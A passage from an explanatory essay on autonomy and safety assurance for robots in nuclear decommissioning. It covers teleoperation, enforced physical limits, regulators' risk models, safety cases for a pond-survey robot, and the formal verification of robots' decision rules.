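That example compares AI with a worker's gloved hands, but a site may also have the option of a remotely controlled arm. Sellafield has hundreds of redundant gloveboxes, some up to 60 years old, which can still contain sharp objects and contaminated pipework, according to Sellafield Ltd's *RrOBO*. In 2023, operators there showed that they could use a remotely controlled arm fitted to a glovebox to move materials, take swabs, clean surfaces and scan for radiation. The site used the arm on a redundant glovebox in November 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Robotic arm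 passes glovebox test at Sellafield*. Where such an arm can do the job, it already spares workers the radiation dose, so AI would have to offer a further benefit.

The simplest option is sometimes basic automation rather than a human operator. When a task repeats, a fixed rule may be easier to analyse than a person's choices. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Status, Barriers and Cost-Benefits of Robotic and Remote Systems Applications* (2023) credits some of the industry's successes to basic automation. A conveyor at Dessel in Belgium, for instance, sorts radioactive waste automatically by measuring its gamma radiation. Sellafield plans to repack more than 30,000 packages of plutonium in gloveboxes that are due to operate in 2029. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Sellafield plutonium gloveboxes pass the test* describes them as fully automated.

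Modern teleoperation can also be complex. The Nuclear Energy Agency describes the software between the operator's hand and the arm in one French force-feedback system as highly complex. A site using such a system must justify that software, along with the cameras and the communications link. The preference for simplicity is a good reason to avoid unnecessary AI, but engineers still have to compare the actual systems on offer.

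### Slow, tiring and dependent on the link

Critics of remote control point to how little it has improved. Most remote handling in the nuclear industry still uses devices very similar to one that R. C. Goertz designed at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States in the 1940s. The Nuclear Energy Agency's experts call direct teleoperation "painstaking" and say it has changed relatively little in 50 years.

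The University of Birmingham's *Our technologies*, a page by a robotics group that develops autonomous systems, calls the nuclear industry "justifiably wary" of autonomous control, but also points to the 4.9 million tonnes of nuclear waste in the UK. With so much waste to deal with, pace matters. If remote sorting is too slow, the waste stays in ageing containers for longer, which carries its own risk.

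Remote control also needs skilled operators. *RAICo tests digital twin robot system for nuclear work* (Salivio, 2026) reports that driving a six-axis arm can take specialist training and sustained concentration, which limits the number of available workers. Supporters of human control can reply that sites should train more operators. RAICo has begun connecting its training software to a simulator for the Oldbury debris work, according to IT Brief UK.

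Sites can also recruit operators more easily by moving the controls somewhere more convenient. Sellafield Ltd reports that staff have operated a robot on the Sellafield site from Westlakes Science Park in Whitehaven. The trial required highly secure networks, according to World Nuclear News' *Remotely operated robot deployed at Sellafield*. This keeps the operator well away from radiation but makes the work depend on a longer communications link.

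Teleoperation works best when the job stays in one place, the link is reliable, and the operator can stop to think without making matters worse. Sorting debris in a fixed cell or working inside a glovebox can meet all three conditions. A long patrol through a shielded building may not, and work in a deep mine usually will not. Some designers provide both autonomy and remote control for emergencies, where nobody can know the conditions in advance. In a trial of robots for cleaning up after chemical, biological or radiological incidents, the company Createc supplied autonomous vehicles that operators could switch to remote control, according to the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory's *Dstl assesses robotic systems in hazardous incident recovery trial*.

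RAICo is trying to make remote control less demanding with software that sits between the operator and the robot. It estimates what the operator means to do and can alter a command before it reaches the arm, for example to stop the arm from moving too close to a wall or the gripper from releasing an object at the wrong moment. Robert Howell, who leads RAICo's work on robot control, told Salivio that the software dramatically reduces the training an operator needs.

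Supporters of human control can welcome the help because the operator still chooses what to pick up and where to put it. But the software overrides the operator when it keeps the gripper closed against a command to open it. The organisations involved also foresee a version in which the user specifies a result and the software works out the commands. The Nuclear Energy Agency's experts expect people to remain in control for the next two decades, with increasing help from AI, and warn that certifying the person and the software together will be difficult. Supporters of human control will have to decide which of the operator's commands the software may override.

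## The case for letting robots decide within enforced limits

RAICo's software can already stop an operator from opening a gripper at the wrong moment. Some people would put similar limits on a robot that makes its own decisions, and use simpler equipment to enforce them. They would base the robot's freedom on how much harm its worst mistake could do.

In the waste store, the site would first make sure that the robot could not topple a drum, perhaps by limiting the motors to a slow speed or fitting a bumper that cuts the power on contact. It could then leave the choice at point 31 to the robot, since a bad choice would usually result in no more than a wasted trip.

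Letting a robot decide only within enforced limits avoids the hardest part of the safety case, which is showing that a learned component will choose well. But the limits may have to rule out some of the actions that would have made the robot's judgement useful.

### The regulators' four-region model

In their 2024 paper, the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators classify AI systems by how much autonomy they have and how serious a failure would be. Dividing each scale in two gives four regions.

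| Region | What the AI does | Effect of a failure on safety or security | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps people decide | Minimal or none | The site may have more flexibility in how it uses the system |
| 2 | Acts under supervision or alone | Minimal or none | People may have less time to step in, and the site must keep the AI up to date |
| 3 | Helps people decide | Significant | People can check the output before they act on it, and need a robust way of doing so |
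| 4 | Acts under supervision or alone | Significant | There may be no time to check, so either the AI must work properly or more robust equipment must deal with its failures |

The regulators' examples for region 3 are systems that help people design or maintain safety equipment. If several reactors used the same system, one hidden error could affect them all. Their examples for region 4 are algorithms that optimise a plant's control and protection. They offer the model as one way to think about risk and do not claim it measures it.

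A robot's region depends on its hardware as well as its software. The same program might belong in region 2 on a light camera robot and in region 4 on a robot with a strong arm. The region also depends on how well someone has traced the consequences, as the turbine-maintenance example showed.

The third position depends on this difference between the software and its consequences. Engineers may be unable to make a learned component reliable enough for region 4, but they can often reduce the harm it could do. The regulators suggest pairing AI with the simplest technology that prevents its unknown failures from causing harm. If conventional equipment restricts the AI's outputs to a safe range, the site can trust the whole design instead of the AI, and the robot in effect moves from region 4 to region 2.

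The regulators' glovebox example shows how a site might decide that a failure is tolerable, by weighing possible damage to the box against the dose that workers avoid. The regulators give no figures, and a sharper tool or more hazardous material could change the answer. Sellafield's remotely controlled arm worked in two gloveboxes without loss of containment, according to Sellafield Ltd's *Robo world first demonstrates the future of nuclear clean-up*. A site that replaced the operator with AI could not rely on that record alone, but it could limit the arm's force and reach so that even a bad command would be unlikely to break the box.

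### The RAIN principles

*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (Luckcuck, Fisher, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) advises developers on how to build autonomous robots that people can check thoroughly. It is a white paper from the Robotics and AI in Nuclear (RAIN) hub, a publicly funded UK research programme. Three of the paper's six authors worked for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR).

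The white paper makes seven recommendations. Developers should assess a robot's hardware as well as its software, including whether its materials can withstand radiation. They should treat ethical risks, such as bias in training data, as hazards. They should combine mathematical proof, simulation and physical tests, and apply the strongest methods to the parts that matter most for safety. They should make the robot's decision-making as transparent as possible and define each of its tasks clearly. They should keep checking the robot while it works, and be able to trace every safety requirement from the design to the finished machine.

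In discussing transparency, Luckcuck and colleagues say that a learned classifier should not control a robot's movements directly. Developers should put a "governor" between the classifier and the robot's controls, a component that is easier to analyse and that checks the classifier's output. Suppose the waste-store robot's classifier mistakes a grey drum for clear floor. A governor could compare that result with a laser distance reading and stop the robot from moving forward.

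They also recommend keeping any existing physical barriers, at least at first, as a final defence if the safety software and hardware fail. Software can add a second boundary in front of the barrier, so that the robot stops before it gets stuck against a fence and somebody has to free it. Engineers can calculate the boundary's position from the robot's top speed, reaction time and braking. For example, a robot that travels at 1 metre per second, takes half a second to react and then slows by 1 metre per second every second needs a metre to stop.

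The white paper favours giving robots responsibility gradually. Developers would start with a remotely controlled robot and hand over a few decisions at a time, first in a version that copies how workers already do the job safely. They would use opaque learned components only where necessary and generally avoid components that keep learning in service.

Luckcuck and colleagues would also keep remote control as a backup, which means the site has to show that the communications link is safe too. This backup is unavailable at point 31, so the physical barriers and on-board limits have to work without it.

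### A robot on a storage pond

Anderson and Dennis (2023), in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, show how these ideas might work in a safety case. Their imagined robot, loosely modelled on a real survey boat, floats on a storage pond and surveys the spent reactor fuel under more than 10 metres of water. It navigates with a learned image classifier. ONR and Sellafield commented on the safety case.

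The robot's propellers could splash contaminated water, it could break down completely and be impossible to retrieve, or it could ignite hydrogen at the pond's surface. Anderson and Dennis concentrate on the risk that it collides with the pond or its contents.

In earlier slides, *Safety Cases for the use of Autonomous Systems in Nuclear Environments*, Anderson (2022) explains that such a collision could damage the pond's lining and let out water from up to 5 centimetres below the surface. A containment wall around the pond could easily hold the leak, and everyone working within 10 metres of the edge would wear protective equipment.

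Anderson and Dennis put the consequence at a personal radiation dose below 2 millisieverts (mSv). Anderson gives 0.01 mSv for a 100-gram bag of Brazil nuts, so 2 mSv equals the dose from 200 bags. The 2 mSv figure comes from experience of this kind of environment, and a real site would normally use its own. Anderson and Dennis think the same protective measures would suit consequences between 2 and 20 mSv. The larger the possible dose, the less likely the accident has to be. According to Anderson's slides, if someone on site could receive 10 mSv, the remaining risk must be below 1 in 10,000 a year, and the site must still reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable.

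The robot might not need a guard. Anderson points out that engineers may be able to show that even its hardest collision could not damage the pond's structure. A moving object's kinetic energy is half its mass multiplied by the square of its speed, so a 30-kilogram robot travelling at half a metre per second has 3.75 joules, about as much as a 1-kilogram weight gains by falling 38 centimetres. Halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter, so a reliable speed limit might protect the pond without restricting where the robot could go.

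A real safety case reached a similar conclusion about collisions. Vega, a remotely controlled robot, surveyed contamination in a ventilation channel at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland. According to Anderson, the robot needed a lanyard so that people could recover it, but no protection against collisions.

#### Whiskers that cut the power

Assuming the pond robot does need protection, Anderson and Dennis offer two designs. Their Method 1 surrounds the robot with whiskers. When a whisker touches something, it presses a switch, which opens a relay and cuts power to the propellers. Like Sellafield's fuse curtain, the device works whatever caused the error. It is also simple enough for engineers to predict what it will do and estimate how often it will fail.

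Because the guard is simple, its whiskers can only stop the robot, whereas a more capable system might steer around the obstacle or reverse. If the robot kept bumping into things, the whiskers would wear out, and operators might start to ignore them or switch them off. Anderson and Dennis therefore want at least a minimal safety claim to keep the guard from operating too often, which in practice means the robot has to avoid most collisions without help.

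Anderson recommends simple guards especially for off-the-shelf robots. Their developers usually struggle to show that they followed the procedures the nuclear industry expects, and Anderson does not think a good record in earlier use gives enough confidence. A site that buys a commercial robot can put a guard around the robot's control system instead of trying to prove that system safe.

#### Rules that steer away

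Method 2 lets the robot avoid the obstacle. It uses the image classifier and an independent distance sensor, such as an ultrasonic or laser one. Engineers would build the sensor's software by conventional methods that meet established safety standards. The classifier and the sensor both report to a separate controller made of explicit rules. The controller reads the reports, picks an action such as turning away, carries it out and then checks the reports again.

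In a one-out-of-two vote, the controller acts if either the classifier or the sensor detects a possible collision. The pair misses an obstacle only when both miss it, so it never misses more often than the sensor would alone, even if the classifier detects nothing. If the sensor misses 1 obstacle in 1,000, the classifier misses 1 in 20, and their misses are independent, the pair will miss only 1 in 20,000.

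Anderson and Dennis considered it infeasible to place a safety claim on a learned classifier, so the safety case would claim only the 1 in 1,000 figure for the conventional sensor. The classifier may make the robot safer, but nobody has to prove that it does. This works only because the classifier cannot overrule the sensor. If the controller waited for both to agree, a single miss by the classifier could cause a collision.

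A one-out-of-two vote also produces more false alarms, because either component can raise one. A false alarm from the classifier could make the robot turn unnecessarily, and the turn might take it towards something else. The rules must therefore be safe whichever component gave the warning.

Engineers can check this with model checking, in which software works through every state the rules allow and looks for one that breaks a stated requirement. The requirement might be that the robot never drives forward while either component reports an obstacle ahead. Some tools check the program itself instead of a simplified description of it. The check can prove that the controller responds correctly to the reports it receives, but not that the reports are true. Anderson and Dennis also suggest a timer that would stop the robot completely if it took too long to avoid the obstacle.

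They were reasonably certain that a site could already use the whisker guard, but thought the steering system feasible only in the medium term. They saw the main obstacle as a shortage of suitable tools, since the methods already existed. The software available for building and checking such rules was an academic project that depended on Java, whereas a safety system would ideally use a language and operating system designed for safety. They also knew of no tool that could check the program's timing by running the actual code.

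### From the pond to ONR's sandbox

In 2023, ONR and the Environment Agency ran a pilot sandbox in which regulators and companies explored how to show that a new technology was safe before a site used it. One of the two examples was a robotically operated glovebox, according to ONR's *End-of-project dissemination event for AI regulatory sandboxing pilot* (2023). A limit that makes a robot safe in one glovebox may not be enough in another, and the pilot's recommendations included a hazard analysis for each way of using a system, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*.

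A group that includes the UK Atomic Energy Authority has also been developing a robotic glovebox with AI to help prepare and process nuclear material. Unlike the pond robot, the glovebox is meant to be built. Burroughes, Marsland and colleagues (2024) describe their work on its safety case in *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics*. Mulvana, Marsland and Boden (2024) explain that developers train this kind of AI on many images of an object in known settings so that it can recognise the object in new ones.

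ONR ran a larger sandbox from 4 September 2025 to 31 March 2026 with a £260,000 award (Nuclear Industry Association, *ONR awarded £260,000 to develop AI capability in nuclear regulation*). The Environment Agency, the Health and Safety Executive and the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator took part, along with Sellafield, Nuclear Restoration Services, Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company responsible for the new Hinkley Point C power station. The University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy and the testing company TÜV SÜD also contributed.

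The participants examined AI for inspecting welds and for characterising nuclear waste. They wrote parts of a mock safety argument for each use, built around three claims: that the requirements were clear enough, that the system met them at the start, and that it would continue to meet them. They considered only systems that learn one task from labelled examples and then stop learning.

ONR found "no fundamental reasons" why the proposed approaches would be incompatible with existing regulation, which gives companies a reason to continue developing them. Whether either system could meet safety and environmental requirements would still depend on its detailed design and use. ONR states that the report is not a formal regulatory position and that a separate team would assess any real application.

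The sandbox's evidence on enforced limits is indirect and comes from the other protective steps around the AI. In one waste application, the AI would estimate how runny a sludge was from video of falling drops, and qualified staff would decide how far to fill the container. In another, a separate gamma detector would check the items the AI picked out. Neither application involved a robot choosing where to go.

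The welding example shows how such checks can leave gaps. The AI would examine X-ray images of welds, flag those with unacceptable defects and clear the rest. A qualified radiographer would review every flagged image but only a sample of the cleared ones. If the AI missed a defect, the radiographer would probably never see that image. The developers aim for the current industry standard, a 90% probability of detecting unacceptable defects at a 95% confidence level. They also rely on other layers of protection in the plant, but the AI's reliability still matters because the radiographer's review mostly catches false alarms.

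The wider advice to ONR now includes something close to the third position. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) extends the regulators' model to include how easily conventional equipment or a person could detect a failure. It describes a group of safety-related systems that the surrounding equipment can "acceptably" bound. These systems would either have hard limits on what they can do or work in fairly closed and predictable places, and other components would detect most of their failures.

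Adelard puts fully autonomous systems in a harder group. Its example is a deep neural network whose decisions are checked by a rule-based system, with a safe state available if something goes wrong. This resembles Anderson and Dennis's steering system more than their whiskers. Adelard recommends developing ways to assure systems up to the level of limited control before attempting full autonomy. It also judges that the nuclear industry is still early in the research phase, the first of three. The first AI systems for low-integrity uses would gain acceptance in the second phase.

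ONR's own summary of the research is slightly more encouraging. It reports signs that a suitable overall design may allow companies to show that some systems containing AI are safe enough. But researchers have not yet found suitable ways to show this for systems whose failure would have serious consequences. Regulators have, on this evidence, become more open to enforced limits since 2023, but a site that wanted to use them today would still do best to start with something as simple as the whiskers.

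### Does the limit remove the benefit?

Adelard warns that the restrictions on a safety-critical AI system could be so strict that the system loses any advantage over conventional equipment. How far this applies to a robot depends on what the guard has to prevent.

The pond robot's whiskers respond only to contact, so the robot still decides which part of the pond to survey first and whether to go back for a second look. It therefore keeps almost all the benefit of its judgement. The same is true of the waste-store robot if a speed limit and a bumper are enough to protect the drums, because it can still leave its route to investigate the heat.

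The robot would lose much more if it had to handle the drums. If it needed to move one to see behind it, a force limit that protected every drum would also prevent it from moving a sound one. The site could let the robot move only some drums, but it would then need a way to tell them apart. Barcodes might work if the records were accurate and the labels were still legible. Otherwise the site would probably need a learned component, and the safety of the drums would depend on the kind of software the guard was supposed to make unnecessary.

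Enforced limits therefore suit inspection better than sorting, cutting or repair. They also work better in an empty corridor than in a crowded aisle, where a robot that stops at every contact may never reach the heat. A person might also have to go in and retrieve the robot each time it stops.

A harder problem is that a robot can contribute to an accident by failing to act. Suppose the heat comes from a drum whose contents are reacting, and the robot decides to finish its survey. It stays below the speed limit and touches nothing, so no guard intervenes, but the site loses time it could have used to respond. The claim that a bad choice only wastes a trip holds for harm the robot causes directly, but may be false when people depend on the robot to find dangers.

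Supporters can reply that a site should not depend on the robot for this. It could fit heat sensors to the walls and treat anything the robot finds as a bonus, just as Anderson and Dennis welcome the classifier's warnings without relying on them. This is a good answer in a waste store, where fixed sensors are practical, but it reduces the value of the robot's judgement because the sensors already cover the most serious dangers. In a damaged reactor or an abandoned mine, nobody may be able to install sensors, and the robot may be the only source of information. The limits would still prevent it from doing harm, but they could not make up for a poor decision about what to inspect.

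### Who sets the limit

In the UK, the dutyholder proposes the limit and justifies it in the safety case, and ONR judges whether the justification is good enough. The law mostly sets goals and leaves dutyholders to decide how to meet them, so the dutyholder must work out how fast a robot may approach a drum. A supplier may design the guard, but the dutyholder remains legally accountable.

In a 2022 article for Policy@Manchester, RAIN researchers argued that regulators in every sector that uses autonomous systems should not only judge individual proposals but also help set and enforce standards of transparency and verification. Common standards would make guards easier to compare, but could not determine the limit for a particular site. Anderson and Dennis stress that a safety case has to consider the specific task and location. A collision that is harmless in one pond might cause a leak in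 another.

Luckcuck and colleagues recommend involving front-line staff in the design, partly because the way they work safely may differ from the written procedure.

The people who set limits may have reason to make them too strict. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, written for the UK government, attributes risk aversion in the nuclear sector to a system that punishes failure but cannot reward success. An engineer who lets a robot approach the drums may be blamed if it damages one, but is unlikely to be blamed for an inspection the robot never made, even if a worker has to go in and do it. ALARP should correct for this, but people can overlook a missed inspection more easily than a broken drum.

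ONR suggests starting with stricter controls while an AI component's reliability is uncertain, and relaxing them if experience shows that they are needlessly burdensome. This requires a design that people can adjust later. It also requires relevant experience, and a robot that has never been allowed near a drum provides little evidence of how it would behave beside one. Engineers could gather some of this evidence by recording each action that a guard stopped the robot from taking.

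A site can begin this process with a low speed and a wide margin around the drums. Before the robot goes in, the site still has to decide how close the robot may get to an unidentified heat source.

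## Can priorities be settled before the robot goes in?

A speed limit and a bumper can protect the drums, but the robot still needs a way to choose between the heat and the survey. The site could settle that choice in advance. Its managers would rank the tasks by importance, engineers would write the ranking into the software, and the robot would apply it at point 31. If the ranking covered every case, the robot would never need judgement. Even people who want an operator to make the decisions might accept such a robot, since people would have made the decision earlier.

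For example, the battery might be at 25% and the return to the entrance might need 15%, which leaves 10% for other work. Visiting the nine remaining points would use 8% and the detour 6%. The robot could do either and still get back, but doing both would leave it with 11%, and it would stop before it reached the entrance.

Engineers could give the robot its priorities as a strict order of rules, as weighted scores, or as a policy that the software learns from examples.

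### A strict order of rules

Under a strict order, the robot compares its options on the most important rule and looks at the next rule only if they tie. The waste store might use this order:

1. Keep enough battery to return.
2. Investigate any sign of danger to people.
3. Complete the survey.

Under rule 1, the robot can't do both tasks. Rule 2 gives the detour priority, so the robot goes to the heat without applying rule 3. If the site swapped rules 2 and 3, the robot would finish the survey.

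Anyone can read this list and predict what the robot will do. But the order doesn't account for how likely a fault is or how many survey points would be missed. A heat reading with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a real fault outranks nine survey points, and would outrank nine hundred. The site could add a threshold, such as ignoring anything below 60 degrees, but then whoever picks the threshold is making part of the decision.

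Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, built a laboratory robot that works this way. It compares tasks first by the danger to a person, then by how close they bring it to its objective, and then by the danger to itself. In most of the trials, if two tasks both kept the person at least 1.5 metres from a dangerous object, the robot treated them as equally safe and moved on to the next rule. Bremner and colleagues point out that the robot's behaviour depends on such thresholds as well as on the rules. A larger safety distance for the robot, for example, would make it more likely to protect itself.

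*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes rule-based software for a job very like the waste-store survey. Its imagined rover measures radiation at set points, keeps its distance from the drums and avoids areas of high radiation if it can. The rover reports those areas for someone to investigate later, so its designers have already settled a choice much like the one at point 31. Before the rover went in, an inspector could ask why it can't go to a given place. The software would test the instruction without moving the rover, and might report that the place is too close to a drum.

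### Weighted scores

A score lets the robot weigh a small chance of something important against a certain but minor benefit. Suppose the site values each survey point at 1 and finding a real fault at 100. Finishing the survey's nine remaining points is then worth 9. The detour is worth 100 multiplied by the chance that the heat comes from a real fault, so it scores higher only if that chance is above 9%.

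| Value of finding a real fault | The detour wins if the chance of a fault is above | Choice if the robot estimates 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18% | Finish the survey |
| 100 | 9% | Finish the survey |
| 200 | 4.5% | Investigate the heat |
| 1,000 | 0.9% | Investigate the heat |

The result also depends on which options somebody thought to include. If each point uses the same amount of battery and the detour doesn't lengthen the route between them, the robot could investigate the heat and still visit four of the nine points, using about 9.6% of the battery. That plan beats finishing the survey whenever the chance of a fault is above 5%. Going straight back scores nothing, although it would warn people about the heat soonest. To compare that option fairly, the site would have to put a value on an earlier warning.

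Engineers can check a score like this beforehand by working out where the choice changes, as in the table. This gets harder with more values. An earlier robot from the same line of research combined all its measures into one number. Bremner and colleagues say this made the robot faster and easier to tune, but people found its decisions harder to understand. The robot was also harder to verify, because arbitrary numbers can give the checking software an enormous or infinite number of cases to search.

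A score can produce the same choices as a strict order if one of the weights is large enough, as Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) note in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*. If the waste-store robot never estimated the chance of a fault at below 1%, valuing a fault at more than 900 would make it go to the heat every time.

### A learned policy

A learned policy links what the robot senses to what it does without a written rule or score. Engineers might train it on thousands of situations where experienced workers made the choice, or let it practise in a simulation that rewards good results. Somebody has to set those rewards, which brings back the question of whether a fault is worth 50 points or 1,000. Examples from workers avoid that question but mix the workers' values with their habits. If they usually finished their rounds because a supervisor counted completed inspection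 points, the robot would probably learn to finish its rounds too.

Engineers can check such a policy mainly by testing it. If it chose acceptably in all 300 of 300 independent test cases, they could be 95% confident that it would choose badly in fewer than 1% of similar cases. That result may not apply to unusual situations, which are when the robot most needs good priorities.

Simulation makes it possible to run many more tests. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use*, the RAIN white paper, cites a study in which a robot showed 33 bugs in a field test, and researchers could reproduce all but one in a fairly crude simulation. That is encouraging for finding software faults, but a robot may have bad priorities even if its software has no bugs. Where developers use unpredictable components, the white paper recommends that they define beforehand what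 the robot must never choose and enforce those limits with a verified monitor.

Some methods learn priorities from examples and express them as rules. Bremner and colleagues describe a system called GENETH, which derives an ethical principle from the judgements of ethicists and states it in a form that can be used to explain each decision. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) suggest that a robot could learn its users' priorities, recheck itself against standard scenarios, and raise an alert if those priorities seemed to conflict with ordinary ethics. Such methods might preserve some of what experienced workers at the waste store know, in rules that a safety engineer can read.

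Verification researchers generally want explicit rules for a robot's main decisions. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends them for "executive decisions", meaning choices about what to do. In *Can we use autonomous robotic systems in hazardous environments?* (2022), Fisher, Dennis and Luckcuck accept that strong mathematical analysis may be impossible for tasks such as classifying images, but consider it essential for high-level choices.

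### Who supplied the numbers?

In the worked example, the robot only multiplies and compares. The judgement lies in the value of 100 and the estimate of 6%, which come from different sources.

People have to choose suitable priorities beforehand, because the decision software that Dennis, Fisher and Winfield describe cannot work them out for itself. At a waste store, the radiation protection team, the manager who pays for each entry and the workers who would deal with a fire might all give different figures. A figure of 100 might also be a placeholder that a supplier's engineer typed in and nobody changed.

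Suppose the site estimated the probability from 50 earlier heat readings it had followed up, three of which turned out to be real faults. That gives 6%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%, so the site could not tell from these records whether it is above or below the 9% threshold. An image classifier might give a more specific estimate for this reading, but the robot's simple, readable rules would then depend on a number from a learned component.

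A site can settle its values in advance more easily than the facts. It can at least record where each number came from and test how much that number could change before the robot chose differently.

### Checking every combination

Once the priorities are explicit rules, engineers can apply model checking to them, as they could to the pond robot's steering rules. Suppose the waste-store rules depend on five yes-or-no facts: whether there is unexplained heat, whether the radio works, whether the battery covers the survey, whether it covers the detour, and whether it covers both together. The software would test all 32 combinations against a requirement such as "the robot never starts a task that would leave too little battery to return".

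Some of the 32 cases are impossible, because a battery with enough charge for both tasks must also have enough for either one alone. Engineers can exclude these cases to save time, but then the result depends on whether they excluded the right ones.

Bremner and colleagues show how this works on a real robot. They put two small humanoid robots in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres, where one stood in for a person and the other followed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The researchers chose these laws because they are simple and well known, and do not recommend them for real use. In one trial, the "person" ordered the other robot to go to a dangerous object, then walked towards the object too. The robot first stepped in to stop the "person", then carried out the order.

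A few trials cannot cover every situation, so the researchers also ran a model checker on the decision rules. They wanted to prove, for example, that the robot would choose a task that took it further from its ordered destination only if the alternative put the person in more danger. When the robot had two tasks to choose between, the checker examined 1,192 states and proved each of three such requirements in under a minute.

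With three tasks, the researchers gave up on the check after a week. Two tasks can compare in three ways on each of the three main measures, which makes 27 combinations. Three tasks form three pairs, so there are 27 × 27 × 27 = 19,683 combinations, before counting walking distance or waiting time. The researchers then excluded inconsistent comparisons, such as A being better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. This time the check succeeded after examining about 1.7 million states, taking 64 to 76 hours per requirement on a desktop computer.

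Three days of checking is acceptable before the robot goes in, although engineers may have to repeat it when they change a rule. A more serious limitation is that the assumptions could be false in the real store. Bremner and colleagues suggest monitoring for this during the mission, so that the robot can react when conditions no longer match those the engineers checked. They checked a software-generated model of the robot's program, but for full assurance they recommend a tool that checks the program directly.

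Engineers can also choose cases where the right answer is clear. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) was early work on this kind of check. In an example from it that Dennis and Fisher describe, an uncrewed aircraft has to make an emergency landing and ranks harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, to itself and to property. The possible landing sites are an empty field, an empty road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. The researchers checked every combination of available sites and confirmed, for instance, that the aircraft would use the road only if there was no empty field.

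### Correct rules with bad results

A robot can follow its priorities perfectly and still fail to protect someone. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield modelled a robot and two people on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. They proved that the robot's decision software would never choose an action that let a person fall in unless every other action did too. Yet on the grid, the second person fell in 72% of the time. The robot made its first move before it could tell that anyone was in danger. That move took it to a far corner, with the hole between it and the second person.

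The grid was much cruder than a real room, so the 72% is weak evidence about actual robots. The example still matters because the proof is valid and the software performed poorly anyway. The software considered only one move at a time, so it could not detect when a harmless move would leave it with only bad options. The waste-store robot could make the same kind of mistake if it checked that it had enough battery for its next move but not for the journey home.

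The rules may also be wrong. Dennis and Fisher describe smart home software that was meant to turn on the lights and evacuate people during a fire at night. Its programmers gave the lights a value of −1, because they use electricity, and people's safety a value of 10. They also had it follow the principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology and forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The lights counted as a bad effect, and people needed them to find their way out, so the software ruled out the evacuation.

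Each part of those rules looks reasonable. Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved them without noticing the problem, so they don't regard approval by the people affected as enough. The team that built the system could not agree on how to fix it, but they could state in advance that the house must always evacuate in a fire, and test the rules against that requirement. A waste store could do the same with a few cases that nobody disputes, such as a visibly smoking drum.

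Another approach is to compare the robot's choices with people's. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes a proposed "ethical Turing test", which compares a machine's answer to a dilemma with an ethicist's. A site could use its experienced workers' answers instead. If they disagreed with the robot's, someone would have to find out whether the robot's values were wrong or it lacked information the workers had.

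Model checking also doesn't test whether the robot's information is correct, and it wouldn't for the pond robot either. If a reflection makes a shiny drum look hot on the thermal camera, the robot will apply its rules correctly and drive to the wrong place. Bremner and colleagues accept that in an unpredictable world they can show only that a robot acts for the right reasons, given what it believes.

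### One person's risk against another's

The numbers are harder to agree on when both options affect people's safety. Suppose four workers are due in the unsurveyed aisle the next morning, and an electrician is working alone near the heat. If the robot skips the survey, each of the four has a 1% chance of harm. If it ignores the heat, the electrician has a 5% chance of equally serious harm.

A score that adds up the expected harm gives 0.04 for the group and 0.05 for the electrician, so the robot investigates the heat. If the group had six workers, the robot would finish the survey instead. A rule that puts danger to people first doesn't decide between them, because people are at risk either way. A threshold might decide it by accident. If the robot ignored any risk below 2%, it would leave the workers out of the comparison, however many there were.

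The software in Dennis, Fisher and Winfield's study adds up the outcomes for everyone of the same type, which tends to minimise the number of people harmed. A designer could also treat one person as a separate type and rank that person above the others. In the earlier physical experiment that the study set out to reproduce, small wheeled robots stood in for two people. The rescuer saved at least one of them in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The outcome depended on electronic noise and on which "person" moved first, so nobody had decided who should take priority.

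Their ranking also put every outcome for a person above every outcome for the robot, so the robot could not come slightly too close to someone even to avoid its own destruction. In a waste store, that might mean losing the robot to spare someone a minor inconvenience, and then sending a worker in to retrieve it.

Managers, unlike the robot, can change the situation. They could keep everyone out of an aisle until the robot has surveyed it, so that a missed point would cause a delay but endanger nobody. They could also ban anyone from working alone near the store during a survey. Rules like these would settle many of the worst conflicts before the robot had to choose between people.

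### Ethical hazards and BS 8611

BS 8611, a British standard on the ethical design of robots, covers the wider question of what the priorities should protect. According to the white paper, the 2016 edition defines ethical harm as anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being, and an ethical hazard as a potential source of that harm. An ethical risk is the probability of the harm, given how often people are exposed to the hazard and how severe it is.

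The standard has designers identify the hazards, estimate the risks, reduce them and check the result. It lists hazards in four groups:

- societal, such as deception or loss of privacy
- application, such as misuse, or a learning system that exceeds its remit
- commercial and financial, such as loss of jobs or unclear legal responsibility
- environmental.

Some of these apply directly to the waste-store robot. A camera used to find hot drums also records the people who work among them, and the white paper says that a site should be able to show that this has not become surveillance. Bias in the data could also affect the probability estimate. If staff had always checked the front aisles more often, the records would contain more confirmed faults there, and the robot might learn to discount heat at the back. The white paper warns that such a bias becomes "baked in" and is hard to remove later.

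BS 8611 recommends that designers choose the relevant principles with users, other affected people and the public. For the waste store, this means asking the four workers and the electrician, or people who do those jobs, before anyone assigns values to their safety. The standard can help a site identify whom to consult and what they might lose. The white paper's account of it includes no rule for weighing a risk to one person against a risk to another, so somebody at the site still has to decide and give reasons.

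### Cases that nobody listed

Critics of setting priorities in advance object that no list of rules can be complete. Dennis and Fisher accept that as machines work in more changeable places, designers find it harder to say beforehand what would be right in every situation.

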